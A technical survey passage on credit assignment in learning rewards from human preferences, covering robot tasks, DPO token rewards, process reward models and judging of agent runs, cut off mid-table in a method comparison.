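A robot collects far more experience than people can label, and that experience shows which states help predict what happens next. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) used how much a state helps prediction as a clue to how much it matters. They trained a small transformer to predict a segment's last state from the earlier ones, and encouraged the reward model to give larger rewards to states with higher attention weights.

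They added a second network to handle runs that win only because the other run went badly. If run A is unremarkable and wins because run B knocks over a cup, no step in A deserves special credit. The second network took both segments as input and predicted the preference label, and its gradients showed which steps had influenced the prediction. Both networks described states with human-readable symbols, such as "at the top edge".

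On an 8-by-8 grid with a simulated judge, the method learned suitable rewards and reached the goal with 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. Not all of this difference reflects better credit assignment. Suitable rewards had to be negative everywhere, and comparisons between eight-step segments can't determine the constant that makes them negative. When the researchers forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best policy. The new method's rewards were still closer to the true ones, at a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE.

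The larger version, Hindsight PRIOR, comes from *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024). It drops the symbols and the second network. A transformer learns from the robot's past experience to predict the next state from the preceding states and actions. Given a complete segment, its attention, averaged over layers, provides a weight αₜ for each step. The reward model then minimises

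$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(r_t - \alpha_t R\right)^2, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t$$

where *L*_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ sets the strength of the second term. That term encourages the rewards to share out the predicted return *R* in proportion to attention. If run A has a predicted return of 2 and weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the targets for its rewards are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each reward still depends only on the current state and action, so standard algorithms can use it.

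Verma and Metcalf argue that people attend to the states that best summarise a run, and that these states also best predict what follows. They caution that importance for prediction is not the same as value, so they divide the return among the states instead of using attention as the reward.

Sharing out the return does not fully solve this problem. Attention weights are never negative, so every step's target has the same sign as the return. In the drawer example, run B has a return of 1, and the falling cup probably affects later states more than anything else in the run. If that step has a weight of 0.6, its target is +0.6, although the person's reward for it is −2. The preference labels have to correct this error whenever a good run contains a serious mistake.

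Attention can also give too much weight to the wrong things, because the details that help predict the next state may not be the ones that matter to the person. For example, it may emphasize a swinging cable that the person doesn't care about and overlook a scratch on the drawer that they do, since the scratch has no effect on what the robot can do next.

Even so, the method did well with synthetic labels on six robot-arm tasks and three walking and running tasks. Verma and Metcalf measured performance throughout training as a fraction of what an agent achieved with the true reward. Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on the arm tasks and 0.59 on the others, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. PEBBLE did slightly better on the four-legged robot, scoring 0.66 against 0.65. In the window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of the labels wrong beat PEBBLE with perfect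 labels.

Several variants help explain these gains:

- Sharing the return equally among the steps worked about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better. The improvement therefore depends on which steps get the credit.
- Teaching the reward model about the dynamics in another way, without sharing out the return, helped less than Hindsight PRIOR did.
- Rescaling the attention to exaggerate its differences made no clear difference. However, the formula limits the largest weight to about 2.7 times the smallest, so it would flatten sharply peaked attention instead of exaggerating it.
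- Making λ so large that the preference labels hardly counted left the agent unable to learn anything. This follows from the formula, because a reward of 0 at every step satisfies the second term perfectly.

It is still an open question whether the attention matches what people look at, and Verma and Metcalf leave that comparison to future work. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the attention picked out the place where the character launches a jump. They regard this as a critical event, but they do not expect attention to match any particular person's reward.

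### Rewards that depend on what happened next

Gao and colleagues look at what follows each step instead of what came before it. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action, which always leads to a neutral state, and a gamble, which leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time. The labelled data happen to include three winning gambles and two losing ones. Each time a winning gamble is preferred to the safe choice, the standard model gives equal credit to the decision to gamble and to the step in the good state.

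Hindsight Preference Learning gives the gamble a different reward depending on how it turned out, then averages these rewards, weighting each by how likely its outcome is in a larger unlabelled dataset. If the gamble wins 10% of the time and is worth 1 when it wins and −1 when it loses, its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1), or −0.8.

Real outcomes are sequences of states and actions, so the method first compresses them with a variational auto-encoder, which has three parts, all trained on unlabelled data. An encoder turns the next few steps into a short code *z*, and a decoder reconstructs the steps from that code. A third network, called the prior, predicts which codes are likely from the current state and action alone.

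A reward model that takes the state, the action and the code then learns from the labels in the usual way. To produce the final reward for a step, the method draws *N* codes from the prior, 20 in the experiments, and averages:

$$r(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r\left(s,a,z^{(j)}\right), \qquad z^{(j)} \sim f(z \mid s,a)$$

where *f* is the prior. The final reward depends only on the current state and action, so this method avoids the planning problem that Preference Transformer has.

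Gao and colleagues trained both models on the gambling example 500 times. Every trained model predicted all the labels correctly, but the standard model gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action in almost half of the runs. Hindsight Preference Learning consistently favoured the safe action.

The standard model's mistake is less serious than it looks, because later rewards count too. If the rewards are 0.1 for the gamble, 1 for the good state, −1 for the bad state, and 0 for the safe action and neutral state, gambling has the higher immediate reward. But its expected return is 0.1 + 0.1(1) + 0.9(−1) = −0.7, compared with 0 for the safe action, so an agent that plans ahead would choose the safe action. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning could still find the best policy, but argue that their rewards make this easier.

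On the hopping and walking datasets with human labels, the new method averaged 90.0, compared with 80.6 for the researchers' version of Preference Transformer and 77.7 for the standard model. The largest gain came when a robot hand learned to turn a pen from a small set of human demonstrations. The new method scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the standard model and 78.5 for training on the true reward. But on a second pen dataset, the new method scored 33.1, only slightly more than the 31.1 from imitating the preferred segments. The standard deviations on both pen datasets were around 20 points.

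The method also did better than the others in most tests where the labelled and unlabelled data came from policies of different quality. In those cases, the labelled data alone give a misleading estimate of how often each outcome happens.

One drawback of averaging over likely futures is that they come from the policy that collected the data. If that policy usually gripped the handle well and then jammed the drawer, the grip will get a low average reward, even though a better policy could follow it with a smooth pull. The main experiments also looked only five steps ahead, so a step got no credit for consequences that appeared later. Looking further ahead helped up to a point, after which results became erratic or got worse, probably because longer futures are harder to compress.

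### Weights from an expert's demonstration

If someone can show the robot how to do the task even once, the demonstration offers another clue. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the distance *d*ₜ from each step in a labelled segment to the most similar step in the demonstration. Its method, search-based preference weighting, gives more weight to the closer steps:

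$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. These weights go in the same place in the preference formula as Preference Transformer's, but they are fixed before the reward model is trained, so training cannot adjust them to fit the labels.

The formula assumes that the steps most like the expert's are the ones that decided the judgement. That can be the wrong way round when a mistake decides it. Suppose the expert swings wide, grips and slides the drawer open. Steps that match the expert's have a distance of 0.2, the jerk has a distance of 1, and knocking over the cup has a distance of 2. With τ at 0.7 and a 50-50 prediction, the label that prefers run A to run B pushes the rewards as follows:

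| | Wide | Straight | Grip | Jerk | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Weights from the demonstration | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.24 |

Run B lost because it knocked over the cup, but the smooth pull gets 13 times as much blame as knocking over the cup does, because the pull looks like what the expert would do. Labels on other pairs can correct this. The weighting makes more sense when bad runs fail by making no progress, since the few steps that resemble the expert's then separate good runs from bad.

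The main experiments used eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 100 or 200 labels. With 200 labels, search-based weighting succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 42% for the standard model, and did best in six of the eight tasks. For closing a box, the rates were 41% and 2%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the standard model did not get the demonstration, but other ways of combining the demonstration with 200 labels also did worse in every task.

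The demonstration alone was not enough. An earlier method that rewards each step for its similarity to the expert succeeded 54% of the time at sweeping but only 2% at opening a drawer. The weights helped, since results were best with τ at 0.7 and clearly worse with equal weights.

The researchers also tested Hindsight PRIOR's way of using weights. They kept the weights from the demonstration but used them to divide the predicted return among steps through an extra loss term. With 200 labels, the success rate fell from 75% to 37% at sweeping, from 59% to 33% at pulling a handle and from 48% to 38% at turning a dial. They suggest that the extra term conflicts with the preference loss, as one would expect if some of its targets have the wrong sign. The test does not show whether attention or a demonstration is the better source of weights.

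Experienced annotators also provided 200 labels for each of two tasks. Search-based weighting succeeded 56% of the time at closing the box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. These results support the idea that human judgements depend on a few steps, although the annotators were not asked which steps they had considered.

The method depends on a demonstration that covers the good ways to do the task. In the main experiments, the demonstration came from a policy trained on the true reward, which is seldom available. If the expert always opens the drawer with its right hand, a good left-handed run may differ from the demonstration at every step. The weights would then be nearly equal or would favour steps that happen to resemble the demonstration.

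### Other sources of step importance

A vision-language model can estimate how much each video frame matters. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare pairs of robot videos and judge how complete the task was in each frame. A softmax turned these judgements into frame weights, and an extra loss term encouraged the learned rewards to follow the same pattern. Because the weights measure progress, a frame that shows a mistake should get a low weight, which avoids some of the problems with attention.

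Ni and colleagues compared the weights with actual progress across ten tasks and found a rank correlation of only 0.48. Rewards learned using the weights reached 0.77, compared with 0.56 for rewards learned from the preference labels alone. Noisy weights can therefore be useful if the labels remain the main source of information. On seven robot-arm tasks, adding the weights raised average success from 42% to 59%, with most of the gain in the harder tasks. The complete system reached 99%, but it also used reward code written by a language model.

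Progress is only part of what a person may care about. Two robots can drive in a nail equally fast, one with the head of the hammer and one with the handle, and a measure of task completion would be the same for both. The preference labels can add this information, but the model often gave no preference. When Ni and colleagues compared its answers on videos with task completion, it was right 51.5% of the time, wrong 15%, and gave no preference in the other 33.5%.

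*LaGEA* (2025) also looks for key moments in robot videos, choosing frames by how their similarity to the goal changes. These frames worked better on average than random or evenly spaced ones. Without the key frames, the robot failed to learn to open a drawer. The method assigns credit using feedback from a vision-language model, so these results support the general idea of key moments more than any particular way of learning from comparisons.

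People can also supply the missing detail by correcting the robot. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) compares a person's correction with the robot's original plan. It treats the correction as better overall and also forms a preference at each matching point along the two paths, because comparing whole trajectories can hide local differences. The resulting labels are much more detailed, but a path can be better overall without being better at every point. For example, swinging wide of the cup looks worse than reaching straight for the handle until the arm gets to the cup.

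Eye tracking might reveal what a judge found important without any extra questions. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which video game players took longer and moved their eyes more in states that could bring a large reward or penalty. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) found that eye movements help predict which of two images a person prefers and how confident they are, but it did not examine which parts of the images people focused on. Using gaze to weight steps would require recording where people look, moment by moment, as they compare videos of behaviour.

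Even a perfect record of what people attend to would not show which action caused the result, since they may watch the falling cup and miss the careless movement that tipped it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues that credit should reflect each action's causal effect. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The credits add up to the total effect, and actions with the same effect get the same credit. An action with no effect gets no credit, which none of the attention-based methods guarantees. But the calculation divides a reward that the environment provides, so a preference learner would first need a reliable estimate of the total.

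## Assigning credit within language model outputs

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. A person who prefers one answer to another is therefore comparing two trajectories that start in the same state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bradley-Terry model to answers as Christiano and colleagues applied it to robots, with an answer's return equal to the sum of its token rewards.

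Suppose someone asks about Canberra and gets two answers:

- Answer A: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. It dates from 1913. It lies inland."
- Answer B: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. It dates from 1813. It lies inland."

The person prefers A because B has the wrong date, but even in this unusually simple pair, the label doesn't show which part of B is at fault. The last sentence has the same words in both answers, but it follows different text, so it is an action in a different state. The label would fit equally well if B's last sentence were at fault.

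More comparisons between complete answers would not settle how to divide an answer's total reward among its tokens. Each prefix (the text up to some point) can be reached in only one way, so the difference between the running totals of any two divisions depends only on the prefix and can serve as a potential. This potential is zero at the prompt and at the end, where the totals agree, so the two divisions differ only by shaping. They fit every label equally well and have the same best policy, but the choice of division still affects how quickly a policy learns and whether anyone can use the rewards to find a mistake.

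### One score at the end

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives one score for the complete answer. It is trained on preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model. During reinforcement learning, only the last token receives this score. Every token also receives a penalty for divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training.

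The training algorithm then has to assign credit. The standard choice, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another network to predict the final score from each prefix. If the prediction drops from 3 to 1 when the model writes "1813", that token gets most of the blame. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use this network. It samples several answers to a prompt and computes each answer's advantage from how far its score is from the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the correct sentence about the capital gets as much blame as the wrong date.

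*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) calls this equal treatment a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. It works because the sentence about the capital also appears in good answers, so its blame and credit roughly cancel over many samples. Longer answers need more samples for this cancelling. If a score is the sum of *n* independent parts that vary equally, the other *n* − 1 parts act as noise when the learner estimates the effect of one, so the number of answers it needs grows roughly in proportion to *n*. Zhang reports that answers in early RLHF were typically about 500 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, averages about 23,000 tokens on competition mathematics.

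In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews of fixed lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With one reward at the end, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and some runs collapsed. Dividing the same score evenly among the tokens prevented this, although an even split contains no information about which tokens mattered. The researchers did not search widely for better settings, so 150 tokens should not be taken as a general limit for end-of-answer rewards.

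### Reading token rewards from a trained policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its original derivation treated the whole answer as one action, but Rafailov and colleagues later derived it with each token as an action.

They start from the same equation as Contrastive Preference Learning, with β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, in place of α:

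$$\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The Q-value is made up of the token's reward, a term from the penalty and the value of the next state *s*′:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) + V^*(s')$$

Substituting this into the first equation and moving the reference term to the left gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

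The left side, called the log-ratio, measures how much more likely the token has become. Summing it over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the return minus the value of the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so its value drops out of the comparison. DPO can then use summed log-ratios in place of returns in the Bradley-Terry model and adjust the policy to fit the labels.

The log-ratio identifies the optimal advantage, which is the reward shaped by *V*\*. A token therefore gets credit or blame for how it changes the answer's prospects, regardless of which token receives the reward.

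In the Canberra example, suppose the wrong date has a reward of −2, everything else has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The reference model always writes the other two sentences as shown and gets the date right 80% of the time. The value just before the date is log(0.8 + 0.2e⁻²), or −0.19. The best policy writes the wrong date only 3.3% of the time, so the log-ratio is log(0.033/0.2) = −1.81 for "1813" and log(0.967/0.8) = 0.19 for "1913". The other sentences get 0. The answers' total log-ratios differ by 2, matching the difference in their rewards, and the person prefers A 88% of the time. These numbers would all be the same if the penalty came at the end of the answer.

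This result holds only if the policy is exactly optimal. A learner trained on only this one pair could predict the label equally well by leaving the date's probability unchanged and making "It lies inland" about seven times less likely after "1813". Ruling this out would require labels on answers that have the wrong date but end differently, or a network that happens to generalise correctly from other prompts.

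Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's log-ratios changed mainly at those errors. They describe this evidence as early and qualitative. They also searched for answers with high total log-probability under the trained model, which by their derivation amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, but keeping more lowered it and made the answers much longer.

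Length is a recurring problem for log-ratios. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked them over 32 attempts at one competition problem and found that their running total rose with the number of tokens in every attempt. Wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, so a high total is a poor sign of quality. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares log-ratios with ordinary reward models that share the same data, loss and starting model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that analyses of this kind show log-ratios can generalise worse to new kinds of text and depend heavily on superficial features of the tokens.

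*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to labels that cover only whole answers. *TokenRatio* (2026) tries to address this by treating each label as a noisy comparison, at every position, of the expected future rewards of the winning and losing answers' tokens. This gives the learner more comparisons to fit, but it also adds an assumption about people's preferences, since they never compared individual tokens.

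### Dividing up the final score

A learner can also keep the ordinary reward model and divide its score afterwards. The reward model is a transformer, so it computes attention weights over the tokens when it produces the score. Chan and colleagues take these weights from the last layer, average them over its parallel attention heads, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the answer. Token *t* then earns

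$$r_t = \alpha_t\,R(x,y)$$

where *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. This takes almost no extra computation. Every complete answer keeps its total, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, and that in both answers its attention is 0.2 on the first sentence, 0.7 on the date and 0.1 on the last sentence. The table shows the rewards from this method next to the earlier log-ratios.

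| Sentence | Log-ratio, A | Log-ratio, B | Attention, A | Attention, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Date | 0.19 | −1.81 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Lies inland | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.19 | −1.81 | 3 | 1 |

The wrong date gets the largest reward in answer B. All the token rewards have the same sign as the score, a weakness that Chan and colleagues acknowledge and that Hindsight PRIOR shares. It does less harm than the column suggests, because reinforcement learning compares the wrong date with what the model could have written instead, and the right date gets a reward three times as large. The first sentence also gets 0.6 in one answer and 0.2 in the other, although it is the same action in the same state. The learner has to average out this noise.

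The table below gives the average reward during training on three tasks.

| Task | Score at the end | Even split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the even split accounts for most of the gain. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to the standard model's 69% of the time, but the paper doesn't report the same test for the even split. Attention clearly helped with film reviews, which were scored by a sentiment classifier, probably on the basis of a few emotional words. So the evidence that early rewards help is stronger than the evidence that attention finds the right tokens.

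*RED* (2024) avoids the problem with signs by scoring every prefix with the same reward model and using the change in score as each token's reward. If the score falls from 2 to 0.5 at "1813", the date gets a reward of −1.5. However, an ordinary reward model learns only from complete answers, so its training does not ensure that its scores for partial answers are reliable.

### Scoring phrases

A single token may be too small to reward on its own. Llama 3.1's tokens include "Brit", "ce" and "neo", whose contribution depends on what comes next. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assigns rewards to phrases instead. Its method starts a new phrase wherever the language model is especially uncertain about the next token, on the grounds that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning.

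The reward model scores each phrase, and training fits the average of these scores to the preference labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\bar r(B)-\bar r(A)\right)}, \qquad \bar r(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where *T* is the number of phrases in the answer. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, in which the better answers seemed to have better phrases throughout.

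When rewards are averaged rather than summed, the labels again can't determine a constant added to every reward. Sums avoid this problem because answers differ in length. The constant matters because PPO then maximises the sum of the phrase rewards, so an extra 1 per phrase would reward the model for padding its answers. Yin and colleagues adjust each reward by the mean and spread typical for its position in an answer, which removes most of such a constant. Without this step, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatically judged test that corrects for length, fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, barely above the 18.9% it scored before training.

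They also trained the same small model, Phi3-mini, with rewards for units of other sizes. Arena-Hard is a second test with an automatic judge.

| Unit that earns a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Phrase | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |

Phrase rewards also did best with two other starting models. Token rewards clearly beat whole-answer rewards with both, so their poor result on Arena-Hard may be specific to Phi3-mini.

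Averaging the phrase model's scores and giving the average as a single reward at the end of the answer produced a win rate of 27.2% on AlpacaEval, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. The phrase model was apparently no better at judging answers, and its advantage came from giving the reward at the right places.

### Labelling the steps

The alternative is to ask people about each step. In the best-known test, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 models wrote step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model learned to predict the label of each step, and a solution's score was the probability that all its steps were correct. If the three Canberra sentences had probabilities of 0.99, 0.05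 and 0.98, answer B would score about 0.05, and the step probabilities would show that the second sentence was responsible.

For comparison, the researchers trained an outcome reward model to predict only whether a solution's final answer was right. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and used each reward model to select one. The process model's selections solved 78% of the problems, well ahead of the outcome model's, and its lead grew with the number of solutions sampled. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 73% and the outcome model 64%.

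The two large models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which only the type of label varied. The large process model replaced the human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data, even when the outcome labels also came from the large model, which could reject solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

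Labelers marked the steps of each solution only up to the first mistake. Without an answer key, judging a whole solution takes about the same work, because the labeler has to look for a mistake anyway, so step labels give more information for little extra effort. This argument does not carry over easily to essays or conversations, where readers can say which version they prefer but there is no clear standard for whether a single sentence is correct.

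The study is now mainly of historical interest. It did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, and an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of label on school mathematics. Reaching 78% also required choosing among many solutions written by GPT-4. In 2026 experiments by Gao, Chen and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model solved about 71% of a similar set of 500 problems with one attempt at each.

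### Inferring step rewards from outcomes

Step labels are expensive, especially if the reward model needs new ones whenever the policy changes. Researchers have therefore recently tried to infer step rewards from judgements of whole solutions. Gao, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using an automatic checker to decide which solutions were correct.

Three of the methods add up log-ratios. DPO learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and the implicit process reward model learns from separate right-or-wrong labels. In both, training constrains only the total for the whole solution. The third, the paper's own method, instead trains the running total at every prefix, averaged per token, to predict whether the solution will be correct. The credit for a step is the change in the running total. The fourth method, Q-RM, is a separately trained reward model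 that learns from pairs.

The reward models were tested on two tasks. The first was picking the best of several solutions, scored by the percentage of problems solved. The second was finding the mistake in a solution from the ProcessBench benchmark, scored by F1 out of 100. The columns show results for two sizes of the language model Qwen3.

| Method | Picking, 0.6B | Picking, 8B | Finding mistakes, 0.6B | Finding mistakes, 8B |
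|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Implicit process reward model | 25.1 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| Q-RM | 27.1 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| Prefix scores | 28.1 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

The methods are close at picking solutions, but DPO and the implicit process reward model are far behind at finding mistakes on the small model and a little behind on the large one. This gap would be expected if the labels determine the total reward but do not determine how it is divided. Some of it may also come from a change of format, because the ProcessBench solutions were formatted differently from the training solutions, while the solutions used to test picking were not. Q-RM's results show that learning from pairs is not itself the obstacle, and the prefix scores show the same for log-ratios.

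The quality of the step rewards also affected the policies. The researchers trained four models with GRPO, rewarding them with the checker's verdict alone or with step rewards added. The rewards from DPO raised average accuracy for two models and lowered it for the other two. Prefix scores raised average accuracy for all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

Prefix scores estimate how often the current policy succeeds from a given point, so a sound step gets a low score if the policy usually makes an error soon afterwards. The scores also go out of date as the policy improves, so the method keeps retraining them on new solutions.

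*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides each step's score among its tokens. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each token influenced the score, so the most influential tokens in a wrong step get the largest penalties. Each token's score has the same sign as its step's score. This is a milder form of the problem with attention, because good and bad parts are less likely to mix within one step than within a whole answer.

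### Judging whole agent runs

An agent that browses the web or fixes software alternates between writing text and using tools. According to Zhang, a run typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. People can still compare the results, as on *DSArena* (2026), where users vote between two complete analyses of their own data without knowing which model produced each. But each vote covers everything the agent did. *TRACE* (2026) notes a similar limit of rewards given at the end of a run, which can rank a successful run above a failed one but cannot separate the useful tool calls from the redundant or harmful ones within a run.

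Tools also introduce facts that the text may not record. Zhang proves that a text record of actions and outcomes may not even show whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half its runs, only when the server has a fault that never appears in the log, and every run succeeds. The restarts may have rescued those runs, or they may have been unnecessary and a restart would have ruined the other runs. The logs look the same in both cases. Finding out which is true requires returning the server to its earlier state and trying the other action.

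The pairs may contain little information about most turns. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that in many datasets of conversations, the two versions differ only in the last turn. The earlier turns cancel out, just as gripping the handle did in the drawer runs, so the labels contain no evidence about them. *MUSIC* builds new pairs that differ over several turns.

Some methods simply apply DPO to complete runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one, AgentQ, which runs the agent several times on each task and treats the best and worst runs as the preferred and rejected ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, also extract a reward for each turn. Their method, iStar, trains a copy of the agent by DPO on pairs of runs at the same task, then computes

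$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}$$

where *a*ₜ is everything the agent writes in turn *t*, *o*₁:ₜ is the history so far, *x* is the task, π_φ is the newly trained copy and π_old is the agent's previous version. One reward per turn is less noisy than one per token. The agent's final advantage for a turn combines this reward with the result of the whole run, both measured against other runs at the same task.

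On WebShop, a simulated online shop, iStar raised the success rate of an ordinary reinforcement learning method from 77.4% to 86.5%. A method with token-level rewards reached 81.5%, and one that compares actions taken in identical states reached 84.1%. iStar's lead over the 84.1% method could be due to chance, because each method had only three training runs and standard deviations were as high as 4 points. In a box-pushing puzzle, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. Both tests used automatic checks of success to form the pairs, so the results show that comparing whole runs can produce useful rewards for individual turns when the labels are reliable.

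Reliable labels are hard to get for long runs when no automatic check exists. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language models and reward models as judges on 1,171 pairs of runs, which lasted from 2 to 64 turns. The best judge chose the better run 70% of the time on average. If its errors were random, each label would provide at most 0.12 bits of information for assigning credit across all the turns. On inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than chance. The researchers deliberately included bad runs that look good, so accuracy on ordinary pairs may be higher. Models newer than those tested, which included GPT-5, may also judge better. Human annotators agreed well with each other on a sample of the same pairs.

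Many of the judges' errors were also systematic. When a task needed no tools, judges often preferred a run that used them to one that answered directly. After a failed tool call, they tended to reward an agent for trying again, even if it repeated exactly the same call. More labels from such a judge would not average these errors out. The useless tool calls would be the only steps that consistently distinguished the winning runs, so a learner would attribute the preferences to them and give them positive rewards.

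## How the credit assignment models compare

Most papers on credit assignment compare a new method with a few older ones, on tasks, data and labels that the researchers chose themselves, so the results don't give an overall ranking of the methods. For example, Preference Transformer's lead over the standard reward model in hopping and walking tasks shrank from 21 points to 3 when Gao and colleagues retrained both. Studies that compare several methods using the same labels are better evidence, but few exist.

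In *PAWS*, Taranovic and colleagues compare six existing methods with their own, which learns credit in the usual way but changes how the policy uses it.

### Copying whole segments

PAWS (preference learning with advantage-weighted segments) first fits an advantage for every state-action pair, assuming that the chance of preferring a segment depends on the sum of its advantages. The network that estimates the advantages is either a transformer or a simple network that scores each step separately.

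The policy then learns by imitating the segments in the data, with more weight on those that have a high total advantage. To derive the weights, Taranovic and colleagues look for the mix of segments with the highest average advantage that stays within a set distance of the original data. The answer is to multiply each segment's frequency by exp(*A*(τ)/λ), so the policy maximises

$$\sum_{\tau}\exp\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad A(\tau) = \sum_t A(s_t,a_t)$$

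Every step in a segment gets the same weight. With a small λ the policy copies only the best few segments, and with a large λ it copies all of them about equally. A good λ is hard to guess, so the researchers choose the effective sample size, roughly the number of segments that contribute to the update, and compute λ from it. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The four possible drawer runs have total advantages of 0, −1, −2 and −3. With λ at 1, their weights are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, which gives an effective sample size of about 2.1 runs.

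The table shows how often the trained policy would swing wide of the cup and how often it would slide the drawer open, with λ at 1, if the data contained only runs A and B. One pair of columns uses the correct advantages. The other uses advantages in which the cup makes no difference and the smooth pull counts as a mistake. Both sets of advantages fit the label on A and B equally well.

| Policy update | Wide, correct credit | Slide, correct credit | Wide, cup ignored | Slide, cup ignored |
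|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for single steps | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Weights for whole segments | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |

With single-step weights, the policy combines the reach from run A with the pull from run B if the credit is correct, but the robot hits the cup half the time if the credit is wrong. Whole-segment weights depend only on each run's total, so the policy mostly copies run A whether or not the credit is correct. It avoids the cup more often than not, but it can't learn the smooth pull from these two runs.

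### Ten robot-arm tasks

Taranovic and colleagues tested the methods on ten Meta-World tasks with fixed datasets. For each task, they trained one policy and saved four versions of it, from poor to expert. In the door-opening task, these versions succeeded 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of the time. Each version supplied a quarter of the 64-step segments. The researchers computed the labels from the log-probabilities that the expert version assigned to the actions. These log-probabilities correspond to the expert version's advantages.

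The table gives success rates averaged over the ten tasks, with ten training runs per task. Behaviour cloning imitates the behaviour in the data. P-IQL learns advantages from the labels and uses them as step rewards in implicit Q-learning, which learns from a fixed dataset and also estimates long-term values.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
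| Inverse Preference Learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
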